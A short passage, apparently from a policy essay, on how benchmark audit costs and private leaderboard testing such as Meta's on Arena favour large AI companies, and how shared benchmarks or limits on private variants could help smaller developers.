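Rules with high fixed costs also favour large companies. Google could easily pay several hundred thousand dollars for each launch, but that bill could keep a startup or a university off the leaderboard. A shared benchmark reduces the problem. If 10 developers split the $190,000 for writing and auditing the tasks, each would pay $19,000 plus the cost of running its own model. Illinois addresses the problem by exempting smaller companies, but buyers who had come to expect an audit would then give those companies' scores less weight.

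The present system also favours large companies, as Meta's private testing on Arena showed. A limit on how many variants a company can test privately would not hurt a small developer, because it could not afford to train dozens of them.
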